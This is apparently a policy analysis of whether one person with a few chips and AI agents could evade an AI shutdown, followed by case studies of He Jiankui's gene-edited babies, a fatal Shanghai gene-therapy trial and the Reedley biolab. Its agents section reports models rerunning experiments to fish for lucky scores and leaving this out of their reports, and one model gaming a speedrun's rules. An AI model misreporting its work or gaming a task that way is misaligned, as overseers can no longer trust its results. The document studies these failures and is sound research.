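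The number of chips limits a lone researcher more than the number of operations. Eight H100s would perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year, and only one of the 36 papers used more than that. But seven of the nine methods for spreading training over many chips were developed on hardware faster than eight H100s. A person at home is therefore better placed to improve a model's design than the way data centres train it. They would also find it harder to improve training across small hidden clusters, because one person would struggle to test the software on enough machines.

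Excluding methods that took negligible computation, the number of operations a method took grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. If both trends continue, the median method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Eight H100s would need about four years to do that many operations.

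These trends describe what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. People at large companies have plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer. Barnett expects that researchers with few chips would run smaller experiments, give up on failures sooner and look for methods that suit small models.

However, the study understates the compute needed to invent a method because it leaves out failed experiments. Barnett counted only the runs reported in the final papers, and the inventors may have tried many other ideas first. This hardly matters for the methods that took the least compute. A hundred failed attempts the size of the AdamW work would take one H100 about three weeks, but a hundred the size of the SwiGLU work would take it about 21 months. The study also leaves out later tests of whether a method still works in much larger models, and those tests can take far more compute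 than the original research.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A method that needs little compute to invent may bring little benefit until someone uses it in a large training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how far the benefits of past methods depended on scale. They measured each benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if the new method matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the compute. They write the gain as f(C), where C is the number of operations used to train with the old method, so that it can change with the size of the run.

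The researchers began with a small transformer and replaced its modern components with older ones, such as an older rule for adjusting the weights. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the design most language models used before 2017. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped.

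Next they trained each design at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains grew. An early-style transformer lagged behind the modern one by about the same factor at every size. The LSTM fell further behind as the target became harder, from a factor of 7.9 to 29.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They estimate a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM at that level of compute. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the methods together may have given only a 20-fold gain.

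They conclude that companies with large budgets have benefited most from better algorithms, and that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their overall rate of improvement is also lower than the draft treaty's, a factor of 2.1 a year instead of about three. At the lower rate, it would take about seven years, instead of almost five, before 16 H100s could train a model in a year that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

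Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar split when they trained small language models at two sizes. Methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Methods known to help at large scale made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline in the larger ones. A researcher who could train only the smaller models might have discarded these large-scale methods.

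But a few chips can handle much larger runs than the small ones in these studies. One H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 10 seconds. Sixteen would reach 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in less than ten days, so their owner could get the full benefit that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the transformer in 2023. Methods that need still larger runs are more difficult. Sanderson and colleagues place the main benefits of mixture-of-experts designs, such as DeepSeekMoE, above 10²³ FLOP, and a single run of that size would occupy 16 H100s for more than ten weeks.

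Some methods that work best at scale also look good in small tests. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Their base model matched the best earlier English-to-French translation system with about a twentieth of the compute, according to Sanderson and colleagues. Anyone who ran that experiment would have known the idea was worth pursuing, but not how much more valuable it would be in 2023.

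A person with a few chips can also test a method at several small sizes and see whether its advantage grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing lead using models that a hobbyist could train. But they already knew which design had won, and they extended their curves across six powers of ten. Someone with a new design could draw the same kind of curve, but would need a large cluster to check whether it held at larger sizes.

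Neither study provides much evidence about the newest methods. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 and left out reinforcement learning, which has since become an important part of training. They also did not test improvements in data. It is still unclear whether gains from these sources also depend on scale, and the answer matters a lot for what someone working at home could do.

### Inventions by one or two people

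AdamW is an example of small-scale work that frontier developers later adopted. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, two academics in Germany, published it in November 2017. During training, many developers shrink a model's weights slightly at each step, which helps stop the model from memorising its data. AdamW does this separately from the adjustment that reduces the model's errors. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments took 1.76 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on hardware a third as fast as one H100. Seven years later, Meta and DeepSeek used the method to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

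Noam Shazeer published SwiGLU alone in February 2020, and Llama 3 uses it too. But Shazeer worked at Google, where he had colleagues to consult and far more chips than the paper needed. Loshchilov and Hutter also worked openly and within an institution. Both examples show that one or two people can do the experiments on very little hardware, but they are weaker evidence about someone who has to hide the work and can't ask anyone for advice.

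Both methods became important because their inventors published them and others tried them in larger models. An inventor with only a few chips gains little from a modest improvement. If a method halved the compute needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, 16 H100s would take 100 years instead of 200, while 20,000 H100s would take one month instead of two. After a shutdown, a lone researcher's invention would therefore be most dangerous if it reached a secret state project or a company in a country that had not joined the ban.

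### AI agents as research staff

A person working in secret lacks colleagues as well as chips. AI agents could do some of the work of colleagues, such as writing code and running experiments, and unlike a human assistant, they probably wouldn't tell anyone.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the best models' horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than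 at coding.

An agent with an eight-hour time horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so it is not equivalent to an employee who can work alone for a day. The tasks used to measure time horizons also have answers that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as much "cleaner" than real work and notes that agents do worse on messier ones. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which requires judgement about what is worth measuring. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

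The experiment most relevant to a lone researcher appears in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Owen and Bye (2026) wrote for Epoch AI. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for post-training, the stage of training that follows pre-training. For comparison, they used a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. Someone with eight chips could supply that much computing in 16 days.

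Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that method's improvement, but its own method made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from improper reruns, Owen and Bye estimate 15%, and they think Sol achieved this by copying older techniques. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still didn't match it.

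Both models also wrote misleading reports. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. A company can assign people to check such claims, but a lone researcher would have to do all the checking personally, which uses up much of the time the agents save.

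This test covered only one invention, and both models have successors. But other studies had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents could do the engineering but performed poorly on open-ended research. In Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five models had 12 hours and access to H100s but fell below the target on a set of 25 research problems.

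Agents do much better when the goal is to improve a single number. For example, hobbyists compete to train a network to 94% accuracy on *CIFAR-10*, a standard collection of small images, as fast as possible on one chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 beat the human record but also exploited loopholes in the rules. A lone researcher could give agents many narrow problems like this one.

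However, success on small models may not carry over to large ones. Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to let a weak model train a stronger one. On a scale from 0 to 1, human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using open models with up to 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on its own production model, the effect disappeared. A person without a large model to test it on would not have discovered this.

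Agents also can't make up for a shortage of chips. Sixteen H100s take about 17 hours to do 10²¹ operations, so they could run about ten experiments of that size each week, however many ideas the agents proposed. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a lack of compute limits frontier research, and that analysts disagree. If compute is the main constraint, agents would help a lone researcher much less than they help a company.

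Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with roughly 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Anthropic has experts to direct its AI agents and data centres to test their ideas. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 AI systems will be able to replace all of a leading company's human researchers. If that happens, and people can get such systems after a shutdown, skill will no longer limit who can continue the work.

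For now, a skilled person with a few chips could plausibly invent a method that roughly halves training compute. A much larger discovery is less likely but possible, since inventing the transformer took less hardware than many hobbyists own today. Chip controls would not prevent either discovery, but they would make it hard for the inventor to confirm that the method works at scale, and would leave the inventor dependent on someone with a large cluster. AI agents speed up the experiments, but on the evidence so far the person still has to supply the good ideas and recognise them.

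### Altering an open-weight model

How dangerous an altered model could be depends partly on how good the published models are.

In its latest analysis of consumer hardware, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run a model that matched the best in the world from six to 12 months earlier. It adds that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

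Larger open-weight models need more memory than a gaming card has, but they are closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index of test results. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

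These figures describe models that companies trained on large clusters, so they indicate what a lone researcher could start with but not what that person could build. If a shutdown stopped those companies from publishing new models, people would have only the copies they had already downloaded. But if companies in some countries kept publishing, anyone could continue to download better models.

One person can afford to train a published model further for a purpose its developers never intended, as Yannic Kilcher did with his 4chan model. AI agents can now do much of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out this stage of training with fairly vague instructions. Sol had OpenAI's internal tools and chips, so a person working at home would probably get slower and less reliable results.

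It is less clear whether one person could push an open-weight model beyond the best closed ones. Post-training has produced very large gains before. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason at length improved them as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so a tenfold increase would have taken around 20 months. Another gain of that size could take a model that was four to ten months behind past the level at which the companies had stopped. But today's open-weight models already have the gain from reasoning, so a lone researcher would have to find a new one of similar size. The agents in Epoch AI's test looked for a much smaller improvement of this kind and did not find it.

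Altering a model is the only one of the three goals that a person with a few chips can already achieve. The most likely result is a model with abilities that the authorities already know about, but with its safeguards removed or with extra training for a task such as hacking. Neither a 16-chip limit nor a ban on new methods would do much to stop this, because the researcher needs only a file that thousands of other people have and training methods that are already public.

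## Who knew about the gene-edited babies

Friends and colleagues might find out about a project that escapes both a chip limit and a research ban. A well-documented case from biology bears on whether they would report it. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. About 60 people outside the project already knew or suspected. As far as anyone has established, none of them alerted an authority that could have stopped it.

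### The project

He Jiankui wanted to create children who could not catch HIV. The virus enters immune cells through a protein made by a gene called CCR5, so he planned to disable that gene in embryos with CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. The fathers had HIV, but drugs kept it under control and a standard technique removed the virus from their sperm. The editing could therefore help the children only if they encountered HIV later in life. Unlike ordinary treatment, it also risked introducing mistakes that the children could pass on to their descendants.

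The fullest account is Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019). He Jiankui earned a doctorate at Rice University in Texas and held a research post at Stanford before joining the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen in 2012. He received a reported $6 million in start-up funding from a programme to attract scientists back to China. He also founded Direct Genomics, a DNA-sequencing company, and came to own or hold large stakes in several other companies. These businesses gave him money and contacts independent of the university. Marchione reported for the Associated Press when the story broke that He had gone on leave from teaching in early 2018 but kept a laboratory at the university.

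In March 2017 He applied to a Shenzhen hospital, HarMoniCare, for ethics approval. Seven people's signatures were on the form, including the committee's chair, Lin Zhitong, a former director of Direct Genomics. Lin told Marchione, "We think this is ethical." After the scandal broke, the hospital said that its committee had never met about the project and that the signatures were probably forged. Provincial investigators also concluded that He's team had forged the ethics papers, but they released no proof. HarMoniCare was not one of the four hospitals that He said had supplied embryos or attempted the pregnancies. Some staff at those four hospitals did not know what the work was for.

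He recruited eight couples through a Beijing AIDS charity and offered them free fertility treatment. The consent forms called the project "AIDS vaccine development". Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team had healthy people take the blood tests in their place, according to investigators' findings described in *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021). By He's account, the team edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 in six attempts before one woman became pregnant with twins in spring 2018.

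The twins arrived prematurely in October and spent several weeks in hospital. One had changes in both copies of the gene, while the other had changes in only one copy, which does not prevent infection. By the time of the announcement, a second woman was carrying an edited embryo, and she later gave birth to the third edited child.

He Jiankui planned to reveal the births a month or two after an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong, alongside a published paper. But on 8 November he entered the trial in China's official registry, which had rejected an earlier application over informed consent and a lack of transparency, according to a report in the Chinese magazine Caixin cited by Sixth Tone. The journalist Antonio Regalado found the new entry and published a story the day before the summit opened. The Associated Press, whose reporters had been talking to He for at least seven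 weeks, then published its own account. China's government ordered the team to stop work three days later.

### What each person was told

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He, counted about 60 outsiders and called them He's "circle of trust". The table lists ten of them. It draws on Science, AP's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) and The New York Times' *Gene-Edited Babies*, which is based on emails that Stephen Quake showed the newspaper.

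| Person | What they learned | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stephen Quake, He's former adviser at Stanford | The plan in August 2016, the pregnancy in April 2018, the births in October | Called it a terrible idea, then urged He to get ethics approval; told two other experts |
| Michael Deem, He's doctoral adviser at Rice | The plan; attended a consent meeting with couples in June 2017 | Told AP of playing a large part; lawyers later denied any involvement |
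| Yu Jun, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Attended the same meeting | Denies knowing that He planned pregnancies |
| Bill Efcavitch, adviser to Direct Genomics | The plan early on, then the pregnancy | Warned He about the risk to He's career |
| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | The plan in August 2017 | Urged He to deal with the ethics; approached investors |
| William Hurlbut, bioethicist at Stanford | The wish to edit embryos, over many hours of talks; suspected a pregnancy by autumn 2018 | Tried to dissuade He |
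| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | The plan and the ethics approval, in early 2018 | Argued against it for at least half an hour |
| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate and adviser to Direct Genomics | The pregnancy in April 2018 | Objected by email and asked to hear no more |
| Pei Duanqing, head of a research institute in Guangzhou | The implanted embryos, a few months before the summit, according to two unnamed sources | Strongly criticised He |
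| Xie Bingwen, a deputy mayor in Shenzhen | The planned announcement, according to a text message from He and two people close to He | No known action |

Several of them knew early enough that a report might have made a difference. He Jiankui's team transferred the embryos that became the twins in late March 2018. By then, Quake had known of the plan for about 19 months and Porteus for a month or two. By April, a report could no longer have prevented the twins' conception, but it might have prevented the third child's. Chen and colleagues think an earlier disclosure could have stopped one or both pregnancies, and how quickly the government issued its order in November supports their view.

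Pei and Porteus had both helped write an American expert report on the conditions for editing embryos, so they knew the arguments against He's project as well as anyone. Pei, who also worked in China and helped organise the Hong Kong summit, declined to discuss the matter with Science.

The deputy mayor is the most puzzling name on the list because, if the account is right, a local official knew about the births before the public did. The university and the national health authorities said they had known nothing. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was not in the circle, finds it inconceivable that the government was surprised, but he infers this from the strength of Chinese surveillance and how little He Jiankui hid.

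If each of the 60 had a 5% chance of alerting an authority, and all decided independently, the chance that none of them would is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the true chance per person was probably lower than 5%. But the 60 were not a random sample. He Jiankui chose many of them, some only suspected what he was doing, and others learned of it too late to prevent anything.

### Why they stayed silent

He Jiankui repeatedly asked for secrecy, and most people went along. "Please keep it in confidential," he wrote to Quake after their 2016 meeting. Quake later told another scientist about the births with the words "Mums the word for a few more weeks". Scientists often discuss unfinished work in private, and they would share fewer ideas if listeners passed everything on. Chen and colleagues accept this but point out that no general law protects these conversations the way the law protects those between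 a doctor and a patient. They argue that the danger of an experiment like this one should outweigh a colleague's expectation of privacy. They also note that a scientist who reported it could have come to be seen as a troublemaker and lost collaborators.

Those who knew also had no obvious place to send a report. Most of the foreigners in the circle had little reason to know how China regulated fertility research, and no international body could enforce rules on gene editing. Quake joked about the "mythical science police". Alta Charo, a bioethicist who helped lead the Hong Kong summit, said it was unclear how anyone would have raised concerns.

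This explains only some of the silence. He Jiankui's university and HarMoniCare, the hospital that had supposedly approved the project, were easy to contact. A single email to the hospital might have exposed the disputed approval more than a year before the births. Instead, the approval reassured people. Quake received a copy in June 2017 and thought the hospital's committee would handle the matter because "it's their responsibility to manage this". Porteus told He to consult senior colleagues in China, which left He to report his own project even though he had the most reason not to.

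Others believed their private objections had worked. Porteus heard nothing more after his argument with He Jiankui and assumed He would not proceed. Porteus later told AP, "I could have raised a hue and cry." Hurlbut hoped a friendly relationship would give him influence over He. By the time He visited both men in early 2018, his team had already tried and failed to start one pregnancy.

Efcavitch, Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus all raised doubts or objections with He Jiankui before the twins' mother became pregnant, and he carried on each time. Each critic knew only about his own conversation with He. If they had compared notes, they would have known that persuasion was failing. A designated office that received their concerns could have seen the same pattern.

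Mello objected more strongly than most but also withdrew furthest. When told of the pregnancy, Mello replied, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this," in an email that AP obtained through a public records request. Mello warned that He Jiankui was risking the child's health, but remained an adviser to He's company for eight more months.

Some people sympathised with the project. Deem, who held a small stake in He's two companies, compared the editing to a vaccine and defended the research to reporters. Lombardi thought the technique was still too crude to be safe, but he regarded embryo editing as inevitable and tried to interest investors in a company that would offer it. Even Quake greeted the pregnancy with "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" A reporting office would probably have heard nothing from people who liked the idea, but it could have helped those who objected and didn't know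 what to do next, including several of the best-informed people in the circle.

### How He could claim to have followed the rules

At a dinner before the summit talk, Charo asked He whether he understood the existing guidance. He answered, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria." Few scientists agreed, but the guidance allowed for such a claim.

The committee of the 2015 gene-editing summit opposed editing embryos for pregnancy "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour, but did not say who would decide when either condition was met. He Jiankui repeated the safety condition at a meeting in California in January 2017, and about five weeks later applied for ethics approval to start the trial. He claimed to have done many animal experiments but never published them, so nobody else could check whether they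 showed the method was safe.

The American report that Pei and Porteus helped write came out in February 2017. It concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it acknowledged were "necessarily vague". One criterion was the absence of reasonable alternatives. Sperm washing already protected the babies from their fathers' infections, so He's project failed that criterion on any ordinary reading. But He could reply that sperm washing does not protect a child from infection in adulthood.

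Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, thinks the report helped bring about the experiment because it failed to draw a clear enough line. Several of its authors reject this and say that He ignored their criteria. Charo doubts that a call for a moratorium would have changed He's mind. Charo may be right, but a flat prohibition would also have affected the people He told. Porteus and Quake would have had to decide only whether He was breaking a rule, not whether He had met its conditions. Hasson and Darnovsky (2020), in *Are we mapping a path to CRISPR babies?*, add that some leading critics objected to He's timing more than to editing embryos.

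The 2025 statement on superintelligence has a similar weakness, because a confident researcher could decide that the "broad scientific consensus" it requires already exists. A shutdown order would be harder to misread if it named the body that could lift it.

### Punishment and reform

On the day the news broke, 122 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in a joint statement, and hundreds more signed over the next few days, according to *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* in Issues in Science and Technology. He Jiankui lost his university post. The leading journals Nature and JAMA considered papers about the twins but published neither.

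In January 2019 state media reported that provincial investigators had concluded that He deliberately avoided supervision in pursuit of fame and profit. On 30 December that year, a Shenzhen court convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. He received three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli received two years and a fine of one million yuan. Qin Jinzhou, the embryologist who had injected the editing tool into some of the embryos, received a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan.

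The prosecutors relied on medical licensing law because implanting an edited embryo was not itself a crime in China. Guidelines from 2003 prohibited the practice but were not binding, and earlier research rules carried no penalties.

The foreign universities mostly examined whether their staff had taken part. According to Stanford's *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He*, a faculty member and an outside investigator found that the university's researchers had no part in the research and had expressed "serious concerns" to He. Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement* identifies the researchers as Hurlbut, Porteus and Quake. The statement includes no judgment on whether they should have told anyone else. Rice opened an investigation into Deem but had announced no findings when MIT Technology Review published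 a later article.

China's laws changed more than the universities' expectations did. Since March 2021, its Criminal Law has made it an offence to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. The government also set up a national ethics committee for science and technology and drafted rules requiring national review of high-risk procedures. In 2024, the science ministry issued ethics guidelines that prohibit clinical research using edited embryos. These reforms made it clear that experiments like He's are not allowed, but they did less to help a foreign scientist who hears about another one, since Chen and colleagues were still calling for an international reporting mechanism in 2021.

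He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and went back to genetics, at first with a laboratory in Beijing that aimed to treat an inherited muscle disease. Hong Kong granted him a visa in early 2023 but cancelled it once his conviction became known. Later that year he proposed editing embryos to protect people against Alzheimer's disease, starting with mice and with human embryos unfit for pregnancy. In 2024 he told the Japanese newspaper Mainichi Shimbun that he had resumed research on discarded human embryos and was proud of his earlier experiment.

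According to 莫 (2026), in *这项研究刚挂出预印本，科学界就吵了起来*, He said in a January 2026 interview that all three children were healthy, but no independent body has ever assessed them. This record shows that He kept working towards the same goal after prison, in public and with some sympathetic customers, but nothing in it suggests another secret pregnancy. Hou reports in *Fertility Clinics Sought Advice from Scientist Who CRISPRed Babies* that a fertility clinic in Dubai was among those that asked for He's help after the 2018 announcement.

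### A death in Shanghai

In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died after experimental gene editing at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. The public did not learn of it for almost 16 months. Unlike He Jiankui's project, this trial had institutional approval, so it is a test of how the reforms handle work that people inside the system could see.

The girl had a rare genetic disorder that slowed her development but did not threaten her life. In 2023 her parents approached Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, and eventually paid more than $800,000 towards a treatment. Borrell (2026) reported in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* that the hospital could approve the trial on its own because Chinese rules allowed major hospitals to test some new therapies without the national drug regulator's consent.

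A Shanghai task force later investigated what went wrong, and its findings appear in *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026) by 央视新闻, the news service of China's state broadcaster. The hospital's ethics committee asked for missing safety data, did not receive it, and approved the trial anyway on 2 January 2025. In February a safety study in monkeys produced warning signs, but Qiu's team did not promptly pass the results to the doctor leading the trial. Doctors injected the girl on 24 March, and she died a week later. Two days after that, the ethics committee met, attributed the death to a complication of the therapy and ended the study.

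Qiu's team published its animal research in Nature in February 2026 without mentioning the girl. Her parents had meanwhile learned how unusual the arrangements were and told their story to journalists because they felt nobody had taken responsibility. Borrell's article appeared in July as part of a joint investigation by Science and Retraction Watch. Nature and the university then opened inquiries, according to Retraction Watch (2026). In November the task force announced the dismissal of Qiu and a colleague, Yang, and barred both from government research projects for five years. Six other people received lesser penalties.

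The hospital paid a modest fine to a local health authority after the death, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). So the hospital's doctors, its ethics committee and at least one official body knew that something had gone wrong, but the public had to learn of it from the parents.

This case is only a partial test, because the 2021 criminal offence covers embryos and the girl's doctors were trying to edit cells in her brain. Stricter rules for such trials took effect in May 2026, too late to affect this one. They limit the trials to top-tier hospitals and increase the penalties, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). Hospitals already had ethics committees in 2025, though, and the one at Xinhua had spotted the missing evidence but lacked the will to refuse.

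### Witnesses an AI researcher would not need

He could not have produced the babies alone. The table compares the people He relied on with those a lone AI researcher would need.

| What He needed | Possible witnesses | The AI researcher's equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory work | An embryologist and the rest of a team of about ten | AI agents that write code and run experiments |
| Clinics and an ethics letter | Doctors, nurses, hospital administrators | A few chips at home, or a cloud account |
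| Parents | Eight couples and the charity that recruited them | Nobody |
| A pregnancy | Relatives, midwives and anyone who later examined the children | A file on a disk |
| Public recognition | A trial registry, journal editors, reporters | The same, but only if the researcher wants credit |

The witnesses who finally spoke in Shanghai were the parents, who had lost a child and had no scientific career to protect. If private AI research harmed people, the victims might never learn where the model came from. Such research also has no fixed date for its results, whereas He Jiankui knew by April 2018 that the twins would be born within the year and would be hard to hide forever.

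He Jiankui told colleagues about the project to get advice, investors and approval, although silence would have been safer. An AI researcher might want the same things. A colleague told about the AI work could recognise an important training method, but would have no hospital or pregnancy to direct an inspector to, and could more easily dismiss the work as a hobby.

An AI researcher would also have fewer people to tell. If three friends know about the work and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. The 5% figure is probably an overestimate, given what He's confidants did.

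## How hidden laboratories and trials were found

If nobody close to a secret project reports it, the authorities have to find it themselves. In Reedley, California, a garden hose led them to a hidden laboratory belonging to Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese businessman who sold faulty medical tests. Zhu was a fraudster, not a scientist defying a ban, but his case is unusually well documented and shows which signs of hidden work officials noticed and which they missed.

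### The hose in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced the building code in Reedley, visited a warehouse that had supposedly been empty for over a decade. A green hose ran out through a hole in the wall, which broke the code. *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a 2023 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says Harper spotted the hose herself. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Arrest Made in Central California Bio-Lab Investigation* instead mentions a complaint about the plumbing.

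Someone let Harper in. Three women in lab coats were packing goods for shipment, and behind them were freezers with thousands of vials, a few labelled with names she recognised, such as HIV. A back room held about 1,000 mice.

Harper told the county and the FBI. About two months later, the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. When she returned, padlocks blocked most of the building. Local officials then obtained an inspection warrant and searched the building on 16 March 2023. They found blood and tissue samples, about 30 fridges and freezers running on improvised wiring, and many vials labelled in a code that nobody has fully deciphered.

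The officials spent months asking the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for help. By their account, CDC staff hung up on them several times and came only after the local congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. In early May the CDC listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, using only the labels. It refused to test any samples, even when local officials offered to pay. A CDC official later told the city that the agency could not legally test a vial unless the label named one of the most dangerous agents. The committee thinks this is wrong. Newsweek reported that the CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism.

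The city destroyed the samples under a court order, so nobody can now establish what was in the unlabelled vials or in a freezer that local officials say was marked "Ebola". The officials had no photograph of the label, and the CDC's staff did not remember seeing it.

### Signs that came before the hose

Several public bodies had already dealt with Zhu's company, Universal Meditech. It registered as a device maker with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2015 and moved to the nearby city of Fresno in 2018. During the pandemic it applied for permission to sell COVID-19 tests, but never received it because its studies had major deficiencies.

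In mid-2022 a customer who was suing the company inspected the Fresno site under a court order. The customer found hundreds of boxes of Chinese-made tests, an unsealed animal room, and pathogens stored in juice and soda containers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*. The site also had a fire, possibly caused by the company's rewiring. When the county announced an inspection in November, the company's lawyer told the FDA that the company had closed and sold its assets to a new firm, Prestige Biotech. Harper found that firm's warehouse the following month.

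A court, a county and a federal agency therefore each knew something was wrong. Think Global Health argues that the business may have left suspicious traces in several government databases, but that no agency could connect them.

The company's employees knew more than any of these agencies did. Zhu hired people without relevant experience, such as supermarket workers and phone salespeople, who would not ask questions. Several testified that they knew they were deceiving customers but feared losing their jobs and thought Zhu might physically hurt them if they disobeyed.

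### What the jury convicted Zhu of

Federal agents arrested Zhu on 19 October 2023. On 6 May 2026 a jury found him guilty on all 12 counts: one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, eight of wire fraud, two of distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one of making a false statement to the FDA. The company had sold more than a million COVID-19 tests for nearly $4 million, and Zhu had given FDA investigators a false name.

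None of the counts concerned the pathogens, which surprised Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). The court has postponed sentencing twice. In October it set 16 November for a motion for a new trial and 14 December for sentencing, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026), so Zhu had not been sentenced by early December.

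Zhu also had an earlier record of commercial dishonesty. In 2016 a Canadian court issued a civil judgment ordering Zhu and several associates to pay C$330 million for stealing an American company's cattle-breeding technology. It also issued a civil arrest warrant for contempt when Zhu failed to appear.

The congressional committee could see no clear purpose for the pathogens in a business that relabelled imported tests. Prosecutors later said the FDA, the CDC and the FBI had determined that the pathogens and mice were part of a failed attempt to make COVID-19 tests in Fresno, and that they posed no risk to humans. The claim of no risk is hard to check for vials that nobody tested, but a failed attempt to make tests fits the rest of the evidence better than a weapons programme does. Even the committee thought the labelled pathogens, apart from Ebola, were inconsistent with a weapons programme.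 Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, speculates that the laboratories could have been test sites for AI-designed weapons, but concedes that Zhu may simply be an opportunistic criminal.

### The garage in Las Vegas

Zhu's arrest did not lead the authorities to all the material. People connected with the business had tried to open a laboratory in Las Vegas and had moved equipment there from California. According to *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a presentation by southern Nevada's counter-terrorism centre (SNCTC), the material went to a house on the city's east side in late 2023. It stayed in the garage for about two years while Zhu was in custody and a property manager rented out the bedrooms on sites such as Airbnb.

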